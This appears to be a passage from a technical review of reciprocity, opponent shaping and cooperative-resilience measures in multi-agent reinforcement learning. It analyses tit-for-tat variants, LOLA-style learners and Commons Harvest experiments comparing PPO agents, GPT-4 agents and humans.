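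In one version, the experimenters defined niceness by hand, for example by counting how much waste an agent removed in Cleanup. In the other, a neural network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions added to the imitator's future reward. Both versions gave older actions less weight. The more slowly the weights fall, the longer an imitator keeps responding to a past defection, so the rate of decay sets the balance between provocability and forgiveness.

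In Cleanup, one innovator and four imitators cleaned and earned far more than selfish agents did. To test whether the imitators were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict all the agents' actions from recordings of play. This network keeps a vector for every ordered pair of agents, and the length of the vector from A to B indicates how much A's behaviour helps predict B's.

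When the experimenters defined niceness by hand, influence from innovator to imitator was 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction. Influence between selfish agents was 0.27. With learned niceness, influence from innovator to imitator was only 0.35, so the version that needs no human definition provides much weaker evidence of reciprocity.

The measure also doesn't distinguish reciprocity from its opposite. An imitator that stopped cleaning whenever the innovator started would be just as easy to predict from the innovator's behaviour. Another limitation is that the recordings come from undisturbed play, and nobody made the innovator stop cleaning to see whether the imitators would stop too. The agents may have merely reacted to the same dirty river, although this is less likely because the prediction network had information about the waste and the apples.

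Eccles and colleagues tested what happened without the imitators. They took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, put several copies of it in Cleanup, and let them keep learning. Cleaning and rewards soon fell. The innovator had evidently cooperated because the imitators' responses made cooperation rewarding. But because the copies kept learning, we can't tell from this result how the original policy would have responded to its new partners.

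In Coins, neither kind of imitator induced as much cooperation as amTFT. Eccles and colleagues attribute this to Axelrod's clarity, since amTFT switches suddenly between two distinct policies, which a learner notices more easily than the imitators' gradual adjustment. They also say amTFT would struggle in Cleanup, because maximising the group's total reward there requires some agents to clean while others eat, so there is no single cooperative policy to compare a partner's moves against.

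### Training agents to be reciprocal

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) objected that in methods like amTFT the programmer supplies the reciprocity, and proposed a learning rule, LOLA, from which it would emerge. An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed when it updates its own. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step too, and updates itself so that this step will go in its favour. If θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' parameters, L¹ and L² their losses (the negatives of their expected rewards) and η the partner's learning rate, the agent minimises

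L¹(θ¹, θ² − η∇L²(θ¹, θ²)),

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ². In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that retaliates gives its partner a reason to learn to cooperate, so retaliation becomes worth learning. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping.

When the policy is a simple table of probabilities, LOLA agents learn something close to tit-for-tat. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed that LOLA agents with neural network policies often learn to always defect instead. One reason is that two networks can behave identically but have different weights, and LOLA then updates them differently. The paper's method, POLA, limits how much the behaviour changes in each update, rather than how much the weights change, and POLA agents learned tit-for-tat much more reliably.

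Zhao and colleagues counted two agents as having found tit-for-tat if together they earned more than 80% of the best possible reward and each cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. The 0.65 limit is generous enough that an agent could pass as a tit-for-tat player without giving its partner a reason to cooperate. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.33 per round and exploiting a cooperator pays about 0.67. If an agent cooperates 64% of the time after a defection, its partner could earn about 0.43 per round by always defecting, more than it would earn by cooperating. Zhao and colleagues call the limits somewhat arbitrary and also report the probabilities themselves, which they say support the same conclusions.

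POLA agents that remember the whole history mostly cooperated with each other but defected against a program that always defects. In a smaller version of Coins, the program took the shortest path to every coin, and the POLA agents again defected against it. These results rule out unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, but they don't show what the agents would do if a defector started cooperating.

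Opponent shaping can turn into exploitation when the partner is still learning. M-FOS, the agent in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), plays tit-for-tat until its partner has become cooperative enough, then takes advantage of it. In a game where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2, M-FOS averaged −0.73 against LOLA, which averaged −2.09. LOLA can become exploitative too. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few of their partner's learning steps ahead. But a policy trained with many look-ahead steps and then frozen extorted unequal cooperation from a new learner trained against it.

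*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mixture in a more recent method, DUOS. In DUOS, a network learns the update rule by trying to maximise an agent's reward over a hundred matches. In use, it has no access to the partner's policy or rewards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end of 50 matches. When DUOS was paired with an ordinary learner, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. On Axelrod's criteria this is a poor response to a cooperative partner, and testing DUOS only with copies of itself would not have revealed it.

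Lee and colleagues then froze DUOS at its final policy and replayed the matches from the start. The ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the final policy alone does not induce cooperation. Cooperation depends on how DUOS changes its policy from match to match, so testing a method like this with frozen policies leaves out its most important response.

Lee and colleagues' tournaments are among the broadest in this literature, with up to nine methods per game, but almost all the partners are learning or adapting. They left out two well-known shaping methods, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, because they couldn't reproduce the published results. In Coins, the DUOS rule was ordinary reinforcement learning with no shaping.

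Language models can also shape their partners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a shaping agent led an ordinary learner to mutual cooperation in every run of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the shaper's payoffs had been changed so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. The result shows that the shaper could influence its partner, but not that it would still cooperate if exploiting its partner earned it more.

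*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor to amTFT. Like amTFT, the agent switches from a cooperative policy to a hostile one for K steps when a running total crosses a threshold, but its K is fixed in advance. It doesn't need the partner's rewards, because it estimates the partner's interests by applying its own value function with the roles reversed. The total rises when the partner's move is worth less than a cooperative partner's would have been. The total can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit.

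Morri and colleagues paired this agent with one trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Two PPO agents learned mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for a joint reward of 2 per round. When a PPO agent played with the switching agent instead, the joint reward reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the switching agent's two policies were frozen or still being learned. When the agent could not switch, its PPO partner learned to exploit it. But in a small version of Cleanup, the joint reward was 16 ± 2 with the switch and 18 ± 5 without it, so the ability to punish brought no clear benefit. Morri and colleagues suggest this is because the main problem in Cleanup is dividing up the work.

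### Do fixed partners test recovery?

The main objection to Lerer and Peysakhovich's three scores is that two of them, Safety and IncentC, do not test forgiveness. Safety measures whether an agent can protect itself, and IncentC measures whether it rewards steady cooperation. Of the two reference partners, one never defects on purpose and the other never cooperates. Neither score therefore involves a partner that defects for a while and then stops, which is when an agent has to forgive.

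In an error-free repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and grim trigger earn identical scores against a copy of themselves, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. Both always cooperate with the first two, and both cooperate with the defector for one round and then defect for the rest of the game. These scores therefore don't reveal that tit-for-tat resumes cooperating when its partner does, while grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection.

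The reply is that learned games are never free of errors. In Coins, grim trigger couldn't recover from unintended deviations, so its SelfMatch fell to 2, while amTFT scored 63 under the same conditions. The experiments with learning partners also support this reply, because a learner tries both defection and cooperation, and it can't discover that cooperation is worthwhile unless its teacher resumes cooperating after a punishment.

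This reply shows that amTFT can return to cooperation, but not how quickly or after how serious a breach. Two amTFT agents earned 5 points less than two unconditional cooperators, and that loss could have come from one long breakdown or many short ones. When the partner is learning, cooperation may also become stable because the partner has learned not to provoke the amTFT agent, so the agent rarely has to recover. To measure recovery directly, an experimenter needs a partner that changes its behavior at a known time, as some of the scripted partners in the Melting Pot test suite do.

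## Third view: what matters is whether the group recovers

On the third view, a group is cooperative if its collective welfare holds up when something goes wrong and recovers afterwards, whatever the individual policies do. The Harvest agent that fired at overharvesters would therefore count in its group's favour, even though it would be a defector by the standard of Gathering.

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence) turns this view into a measurement. It defines cooperative resilience as the ability of a group of people, machines or both to "anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from, and transform" when disruptions threaten their shared welfare. Resilience in this sense is broader than robustness. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience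 in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the two, for agents that share a reward.

### From welfare curves to one score

The method has four stages. In the first, the experimenter picks several indicators of welfare for which higher is better, such as the number of apples left in an orchard. For each indicator, the experimenter combines the agents' individual values into a performance curve P(t), from runs with the disruption, and a reference curve R(t), from runs without it. The reference curve shows only how the group normally behaves, so unlike a sustainability cut-off, it doesn't have to represent a good level.

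The second stage scores each disruption. Let t_i be the time when it strikes, t_f the time when performance is at its lowest, and t_r the end of the recovery period, which the experimenter chooses. The failure profile F and the recovery profile G compare the two curves before and after the low point:

F = ∫P(t)dt / ∫R(t)dt, with both integrals running from t_i to t_f;

G = ∫P(t)dt / ∫R(t)dt, with both integrals running from t_f to t_r.

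Both equal 1 if the disruption makes no difference. With Δt_f = t_f − t_i and Δt_r = t_r − t_f, the score for that disruption is

J = (t_i + F Δt_f + G Δt_r) / (t_i + Δt_f + Δt_r).

Suppose an undisturbed group always has 40 apples. After a shock at step 40, the disturbed group averages 20 apples until its low point at step 60. It then averages 30 apples until step 100. F is 0.5 and G is 0.75, so J = (40 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.75 × 40)/100 = 0.80.

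Suppose another group loses a third of its apples at step 40 and never regains any. F and G are both 2/3, and J = (40 + 2/3 × 60)/100, which is also 0.80. Whenever the reference is flat, the score depends only on how much the group loses in total, so it can't distinguish a group that recovers from one that doesn't. Recovery time would separate the two groups.

The score also depends on when the shock comes, because the group gets full marks for all the time before t_i. If the first group's shock had come at step 10, with the same fall and recovery over the next 60 steps, J would have been (10 + 10 + 30)/70, or 0.71.

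The third stage combines successive disruptions. From two consecutive scores J₁ and J₂ it computes

((J₁ + J₂)/2) × (1 + J₂ − J₁),

keeps the result between 0 and 1, and repeats the process with the next score. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which is more than either score. A group that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The purpose is to reward groups that cope better with each new shock.

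The last stage takes the harmonic mean of the K indicators' scores, which is K divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. This penalises a group that does badly on any one indicator. If three indicators score 0.8 and the fourth scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.46, while the ordinary average is 0.65.

### Vanishing apples and visiting bots

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the method on Commons Harvest, an orchard game in the Melting Pot suite. As in Harvest, the chance of regrowth depends on how many apples are left nearby, which here means on the same tree. A tree disappears for good once agents take its last apple. The four indicators were apples per agent, trees per agent, equality of consumption (based on the Gini coefficient) and a hunger index.

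In some groups, each agent had its own network, trained by reinforcement learning (PPO) with a reward of 1 per apple. Training lasted 1.28 million steps in total and did not include the disruptions used in the test. In other groups, GPT-4 controlled the agents. A program gave the model a text description of what each agent could see, and other modules handled memory, planning and reflection.

In the first experiment, a shock made each apple disappear with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but left at least one on every tree. The PPO groups faced one shock at step 250, two at steps 50 and 250, or three at steps 50, 250 and 400. For the GPT-4 groups, whose agents took turns carrying out whole plans, the shocks came in rounds 5, 25 and 40. The three probabilities and three shock counts made nine scenarios. Each published example curve averages five episodes.

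Resilience generally fell as the shocks became larger and more frequent. It fell further in the GPT-4 groups, which harvested quickly and eventually lost all their trees, and the PPO groups mostly scored higher. In some cases, though, resilience rose with more or larger shocks. When 30% of the apples were removed, PPO groups scored higher after three shocks than after two, and GPT-4 groups showed a similar reversal at 50%. With two shocks, PPO groups also scored higher at 50% removal than at 30%.

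Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the higher scores after three shocks to transformation, meaning that a group tolerates later shocks better after experiencing earlier ones. This explanation is hard to accept for the PPO agents, because they had finished training and the network described in the paper is feedforward, with no memory of earlier steps. The agents could respond to there being fewer apples, but they could not learn from a previous shock.

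The formula could produce the same pattern without any adaptation. Suppose a group's welfare drops to half its reference level at step 50 and stays there. If t_i counts from the start of the run and each scoring window ends at the next shock, the group gets (50 + 100)/250 = 0.60 for the shock at step 50 and (250 + 75)/400 = 0.81 for the shock at step 250. The third stage counts this as an improvement and gives a score of 0.86, although the group did equally badly after both shocks. Chance may also have contributed if each score is based on only a few episodes.

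The second experiment disrupted the groups by adding two bots that harvested without restraint. The bots joined the PPO groups at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps. They joined the GPT-4 groups in round 10 and stayed for 5, 10 or 15 rounds. Longer stays lowered resilience in both kinds of group, but this time the GPT-4 groups scored higher than the PPO groups for every length of stay.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4 agents adapted to the bots' behaviour, because after the bots left, the number of apples turned back towards the reference curve in the GPT-4 groups but kept changing at the same rate as before in the PPO groups. This may be right, but the comparison is uneven. The bots moved only half the time in the GPT-4 runs, and in the published curves they stayed for 75 steps with PPO and 10 rounds with GPT-4. The orchard would also lose apples more slowly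 with two fewer harvesters, even if the remaining agents behaved as before.

Scores are also hard to compare across groups because each is relative to the group's own undisturbed runs. A group that would have stripped the orchard anyway has less to lose when bots arrive. The scores are suitable for measuring how much a disruption hurts a particular group, but not for ranking different kinds of agents.

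### People compared with GPT-4

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues recognised this problem when they compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents. Both kinds of group played Commons Harvest with six trees and at most 64 apples, and only some groups could communicate. Every episode included a bot that harvested unsustainably throughout. Episodes also had one, two or three shocks, with the same removal probabilities as in the 2024 experiment.

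The people controlled their agents by keyboard and, like the artificial agents, saw only what was near them. They were told to collect as many apples as possible, and they knew that a tree would disappear if someone took its last apple. After each scenario, the GPT-4 agents answered ten fixed questions and ten based on what had just happened, and carried the lessons into the next scenario.

The experimenters put all the groups on the same scale by replacing their separate references with a shared one. For each indicator, they averaged each of the four types of group over five episodes, took the median of each average over time, and then took the median of those four medians. A score of 1 now means that a group did as well as this shared reference.

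Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups in every shock setting, and people who could talk scored highest. Communication helped people only a little, since their scores were already high and hardly fell as the shocks got worse. Without communication, the GPT-4 groups' scores dropped sharply in the harder scenarios. With communication, their scores were higher at every shock level and fell steeply only when the shocks were both large and frequent. The GPT-4 groups tended to finish with no apples or trees, while the human groups usually had some left.

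The shared baseline makes the groups comparable, but it also means that a group that always leaves more apples than the baseline can score above 1 on that indicator, even if it never regains anything after a shock. The baseline is also flat, with a single number per indicator, so the score no longer separates failure from recovery. The gap between people and GPT-4 therefore reflects how many apples they usually left on the trees as well as how they dealt with shocks.

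(The 2025 paper also prints F and G differently, as the integral of P/R, without dividing by the length of the phase. In the earlier example, an undisturbed run would then score 20.4 instead of 1. Since the paper says that 1 means no loss and gives scores near that value, the calculation presumably did include the division.)

Both people and GPT-4 agents played the nine scenarios in order from mildest to harshest, so they had more experience by the time they faced the larger shocks. People's scores may have stayed steady because larger shocks barely affected them, or because practice offset their effect.

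Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then gave people a harder version with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps instead of 250. They left GPT-4 out because its groups had already exhausted the orchard in the shorter version. Every human score stayed above 0.79 when people could communicate. Scores were also high without communication, except for one clear drop with three shocks at 30% removal. On average, about a quarter of the maximum number of apples and 60% of the trees remained, which suggests that people often spared the last apple on a tree.

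People do not always manage shared resources this well. *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (2020) reports an experiment in which 31 groups in China and Spain harvested a virtual forest for profit. Only two groups settled at the maximum sustainable yield. The rest harvested too much, and about half of them passed a point of no recovery or were heading for it. The high human scores in Commons Harvest may therefore depend on the game and its instructions.

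It is also unclear how communication helped. People sent ten-second voice messages, GPT-4 agents wrote messages of up to 50 words, and both had to put each message into one of six categories. Most messages shared information about the orchard, while agreements and proposals for a joint strategy were rare. In the fishery and other shared-resource simulations of *Cooperate or Collapse*, groups of language models overused the resource by 22% when they could not communicate. Unlike in the orchard, most conversations in these simulations led to agreement on a harvest limit at or below the sustainable level.

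GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of the gap between it and people is a poor guide to current models. Newer models may still fail in the same way, since the language-model teams that Guo and colleagues tested in 2026 also used up their apples in Harvest.

### Training agents on what resilient groups do

If the score identifies groups that handle disruptions well, it could also help train them. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, tried this in a small orchard, an 8 × 8 grid with one tree of 16 apples and two agents that could see the whole grid.

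They first recorded 500 runs of 1,000 steps in which the agents moved at random and some of the apples vanished at step 500. They ranked the runs by resilience and looked for a reward function that would give higher-ranked runs a higher total. In one version of the method, a pair of runs in which the first is more resilient adds

max(0, δ − (total reward of the first − total reward of the second))

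to a loss that the procedure minimises. The pair adds nothing once the first run is ahead by at least the margin δ, which is either 1 or the difference in their resilience scores. Another version converts the difference in total reward into a probability that the first run ranks higher, and makes the observed rankings as probable as possible.

New agents then trained with PPO on the learned reward, either alone or together with the usual reward for eating apples. They never received the resilience score. The combination, which the paper calls the hybrid incentive structure, worked best when the learned reward used six hand-chosen features: the number of apples left, each agent's distance to the nearest apple, the difference between those distances, and the density of apples around each agent.

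Proximity and local density received high positive weights, so an agent is rewarded for staying near apples without eating them, and it loses that reward when the last apple is gone. This is probably why the hybrid agents harvest with restraint. They may never need to respond to their partner as tit-for-tat or amTFT does, because the reward makes restraint worthwhile in itself.

The test lasted 5,000 steps and included three disruptions. Apples vanished at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. The experimenters compared the hybrid agents with random agents, ordinary PPO agents and agents trained with QMIX over 500 episodes. QMIX is a method that learns a joint value from the agents' individual value estimates.

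Hybrid agents ate more apples than the random, PPO and QMIX agents and kept the orchard alive longer. They took the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than the other groups. Their resilience scores were higher than those of the random and PPO agents, but the difference from QMIX was not statistically significant, even though the hybrid and QMIX agents clearly differed in how much they ate and how often they destroyed the orchard.

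A larger test used a 16 × 16 grid with four agents and three trees. The experimenters learned a new reward from 400 random runs and tested each kind of agent in 50 episodes of 2,000 steps, in which apples vanished at step 300. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for resilience.

| | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
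| Hybrid reward | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 22.93 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 16.74 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.274 ± 0.293 | 14.51 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The hybrid agents again ate more and kept the orchard going longer than the PPO agents. Both differences were significant, but the difference in resilience was not. The training method therefore looks better on survival and consumption than on the resilience score that produced the rankings.

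It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from those rankings. The hand-chosen features already contain useful knowledge about orchards. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the result, but add that the features alone don't automatically produce good policies. One could measure the rankings' contribution by training agents on the same six features with weights that ignore resilience.

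### Recovery without cooperation

A group's score can rise for reasons that have little to do with cooperation, such as the orchard regrowing by itself. In all three studies, the vanishing apples left something to regrow from, so the orchard would recover if the group stayed away. If the group never ate, its equality and hunger would also be the same with and without the shock, so it could score close to 1 when compared with its own undisturbed runs.

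Something like this happened in the 2026 work, where several of the learned rewards produced agents that scored high on resilience and preserved apples but harvested very little. The experimenters avoided these agents by also requiring high consumption, few last apples eaten and little variation between episodes. That was sensible, but it means resilience alone was not enough to identify the agents they wanted.

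Regrowth does not always restore the apples, however. The random agents on the larger grid ate the last apple in every episode, and ordinary PPO agents did so in half of theirs. Agents that keep harvesting must leave enough apples for regrowth, so a group that eats well and still has apples at the end has shown some restraint. To find out how much of a recovery is due to the agents, an experimenter could repeat the shock with agents that stand still and measure how fast the apples return on their own.

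A group can also recover by shutting someone out. The equality index should penalize this, but only modestly. If four of five agents that normally eat equal amounts keep the fifth from eating at all, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.2 and equality falls to 0.8. If the hunger index also falls to 0.8 of its reference while the apple and tree measures stay at theirs, the harmonic mean is 4/(1 + 1 + 1.25 + 1.25), or 0.89. Starving one member in five therefore lowers the group's score by about a tenth, which the group could offset by preserving more apples and trees.

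Exclusion may sometimes be the right response. In the comparison of people and GPT-4, equality was slightly lower in groups that could communicate, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that these groups restricted the bot's access to apples. They infer this from the averages and did not track who blocked whom. If they are right, the groups scored lower on the index for restraining a bot that was destroying the orchard, just as they would have for keeping apples from a harmless player.

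The 2026 version protects better because it tracks each agent's consumption as a separate indicator. With two agents there are five indicators, and if one agent's consumption scores 0.1 while the other four indicators score 1, the harmonic mean falls to 0.36. But the measure only detects losses relative to the reference run. If one agent already exploits the other before the disruption, the reference includes that exploitation, and a group that returns to that state counts as fully recovered.

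Even when nobody is excluded or exploited, similar group results can come from different individual behaviour. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine open-weight language models with people who had played the Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. The model selected for closer study reproduced the early decline in human cooperation and its later levelling off. But its agents varied less than people did, and their cooperation depended differently on their neighbours' behaviour. Two groups with the same welfare curve may therefore react differently when a member makes a mistake or is replaced.

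## What one error does to a cooperating pair

For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, we can work out what a mistake does to a pair before running any test. Suppose that players A and B use the same strategy and have cooperated in every round so far. In round 0, A defects by mistake, and after that neither player errs again. With A's move first, play continues like this:

| Both players use | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
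|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |

Two tit-for-tat players never recover. In round 1, A copies B's cooperation while B copies A's defection, so they trade places, and they trade places again in every later round. With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Two grim-trigger players do worse, because they defect from round 1 onwards and earn 1 point each. (If grim trigger counts only the partner's defections, A cooperates once more in round 1 and mutual defection starts in round 2.)

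With win-stay lose-shift, A repeats its defection because it earned 5, while B switches to defection because it earned 0. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation in round 2. This ability to correct mistakes helps explain the strategy's success in Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*.

Generous tit-for-tat is missing from the table because its path depends on chance. In round 1, A cooperates and B forgives with probability g. If B doesn't forgive, it defects, and A then forgives with probability g in round 2. With one chance to recover each round, the pair takes 1/g rounds on average, or three when g is 1/3, but the time varies widely. Cooperation is back by round 2 in 56% of runs and by round 8 in 96%. In 30% of runs, the first three rounds after the error look exactly like tit-for-tat, so an experimenter has to repeat the test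 many times or watch for longer.

These trajectories apply only when a strategy plays a copy of itself. If a win-stay lose-shift player meets one who always cooperates, a mistake by either ends mutual cooperation. The win-stay lose-shift player then earns 5 points by defecting, so it keeps defecting until the next mistake.

### Quick recovery can be expensive

Mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points per round, a round in which only one player defects gives 5, and mutual defection gives 2. One error therefore makes two win-stay lose-shift players lose 1 point in round 0 and 4 in round 1, or 5 in total. Two generous tit-for-tat players never both defect in the same round. On average, they have three rounds with a single defector, counting the error itself, and lose 3 points. A test that measures only recovery time would rank win-stay lose-shift higher because it recovers sooner, even though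 the pair loses more points.

The loss also falls entirely on the partner. Over rounds 0 and 1, A, the win-stay lose-shift player who erred, earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as for two rounds of cooperation, while the partner earns 0 + 1 = 1. A would therefore have lost nothing by defecting deliberately, and would have gained if later points count for less than present ones. In general, win-stay lose-shift deters such defections only if 2R > T + P, and with Axelrod's payoffs the two sides are equal.

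### Errors at a constant rate

Now suppose that in every round each player makes the opposite of its intended move with probability e. The outcomes then form a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next round depend only on the outcome of the current one. For two tit-for-tat players they are:

| Now \ next | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | e² |
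| CD | e(1 − e) | e² | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) |
| DC | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² | e² | e(1 − e) |
| DD | e² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² |

Each row and each column adds up to 1, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. For any e strictly between 0 and 1, this is the only stable distribution, and the pair approaches it from any starting point. In the long run, tit-for-tat players cooperate half the time and earn (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, whether they err once in ten moves or once in a million. This is less than the 2.5 points they average while alternating, because the next error ends the alternation and is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

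Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?*, say that one of the strategy's two weaknesses is that it cannot correct mistakes.

The error rate determines how quickly cooperation declines. If two tit-for-tat players start out cooperatively, each cooperates in round n with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ), where e is the error rate. With 1% errors, that is 91% in round 10 and 57% in round 100. With 0.1% errors, it is still 91% in round 100, so a short test with a low error rate would make tit-for-tat look robust.

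The type of error also matters. If mistakes only ever turn cooperation into defection, a tit-for-tat pair eventually reaches mutual defection and stays there, because only mistaken cooperation could end it. In an experiment that injects only defections, each player can therefore expect to average 1 point per round in the long run, not 2.25.

The same calculation for other pairs, with errors in both directions at a rate of 1%, gives:

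| Both players use | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Points per player and round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 98% | 2.99 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 94% | 2.97 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 96% | 2.95 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 0.5% | 1.04 |

Grim trigger can leave mutual defection only if both players err in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds at this error rate. Win-stay lose-shift again produces more mutual cooperation than generous tit-for-tat but scores fewer points.

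### How much forgiveness is safe

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) lists three ways to deal with errors of execution: make a reciprocating strategy generous, make it contrite, or use win-stay lose-shift instead. Molander's remedy is generosity, and he showed that a player can be somewhat generous without inviting exploitation. The safe amount of generosity depends on two ways of taking advantage of a forgiving partner.

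One is to defect once and then cooperate again. The defector gains T − R at once. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the defector then gets S instead of R. The defection doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), so that g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The other is to defect in every round. The partner then cooperates with probability g each time, so the defector averages gT + (1 − g)P. This is no better than steady cooperation if

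gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, so that g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The highest safe level of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits. With Axelrod's payoffs, this is the first limit, 1/3, because greed (T − R) is larger than fear (P − S), which makes occasional defection the greater danger. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the limits are 2/3 and 1/2. The second limit is now smaller because fear is larger than greed, and the greater danger is a constant defector.

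Both limits apply when errors are rare and later rounds count as much as the present one. If a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, the loss from retaliation counts for less, and the limit on g falls from 0.33 to about 0.26. The limit reaches zero when a point in the next round is worth two thirds of a point now.

Evolutionary simulations also end at roughly this level of forgiveness. In Nowak and Sigmund's *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), players with random strategies copied more successful ones. Near-constant defectors spread first, then a strategy close to tit-for-tat displaced them, and finally a generous version took over. In the run that Szabó and Fáth show, the successive winners after the defectors forgave 1%, 8%, 15%, 22%, 29% and finally 36% of defections, just above one third.

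Responding strongly to a partner's last move deters defection but also prolongs the effect of an error, which matters when interpreting a recovery test. A player who looks only at the partner's last move cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. The difference p − q measures the player's responsiveness, and when two players with the same p and q meet, the effect of an error is multiplied by p − q each round. For tit-for-tat the difference is 1, so the error never fades, and for generous tit-for-tat it is 2/3. A player who always answers cooperation with cooperation could make errors fade faster only by becoming less responsive, and below 2/3 its retaliation would no longer deter a single defection. A strategy can escape this limit only by using more information than the partner's last move, as win-stay lose-shift does by also using its own last move.

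### The price of forgiveness

Forgiving strategies still lose points against a partner who never cooperates. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with a constant defector in a third of all rounds, earning 0.67 points per round and giving the defector 2.33. Win-stay lose-shift does worse, averaging 0.5 points. It defects after getting 0 and cooperates after getting 1, so it cooperates in half of all rounds. The defector then averages 3 points, as much as it could have earned by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the defector gets only 1 point per round after the first.

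Tit-for-two-tats seems to avoid this problem by retaliating only after two defections in a row. After a single mistake, cooperation is back in round 1, and a constant defector gets only two rounds of cooperation. But the rule is predictable and therefore exploitable, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out. A partner who defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points per round, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5.

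Lerer and Peysakhovich's Safety score, which uses a constant defector as its reference partner, would not detect this weakness. Generous tit-for-tat avoids it by forgiving defections at random. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat* objects that randomness is hard to justify in public policy, which is fair but has little force for software agents.

### Contrition, and errors that only one player sees

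Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from an error without forgiving defectors. It keeps track of each player's standing, which is good at the start. A player who defects against someone in good standing falls into bad standing. Cooperating restores good standing. Defecting against someone in bad standing is justified, so it does not put the defector in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when its own standing is good and its partner's is bad.

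A's mistake puts A in bad standing. In round 1, A cooperates and B defects. B's defection is justified, so A doesn't retaliate. In round 2, both are in good standing and cooperate. Over the round with the mistake and round 1, each player earns 5 points instead of 6, so the pair loses 2 points in total, fewer than with generous tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. With a 1% error rate, the players average 2.98 points each per round. A constant defector never regains good standing, so its partner cooperates only in the first round.

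All this depends on both players agreeing about who did wrong. Suppose both cooperate but A records B's move as a defection. In round 1, A defects and considers this justified, while B, who knows of no offence, cooperates and concludes that A is in bad standing. In round 2, B retaliates and A cooperates, because A thinks B has just made amends. A then sees B's retaliation as a new offence. The two take turns defecting forever, as two tit-for-tat players would, and each believes that only its own defections are justified.

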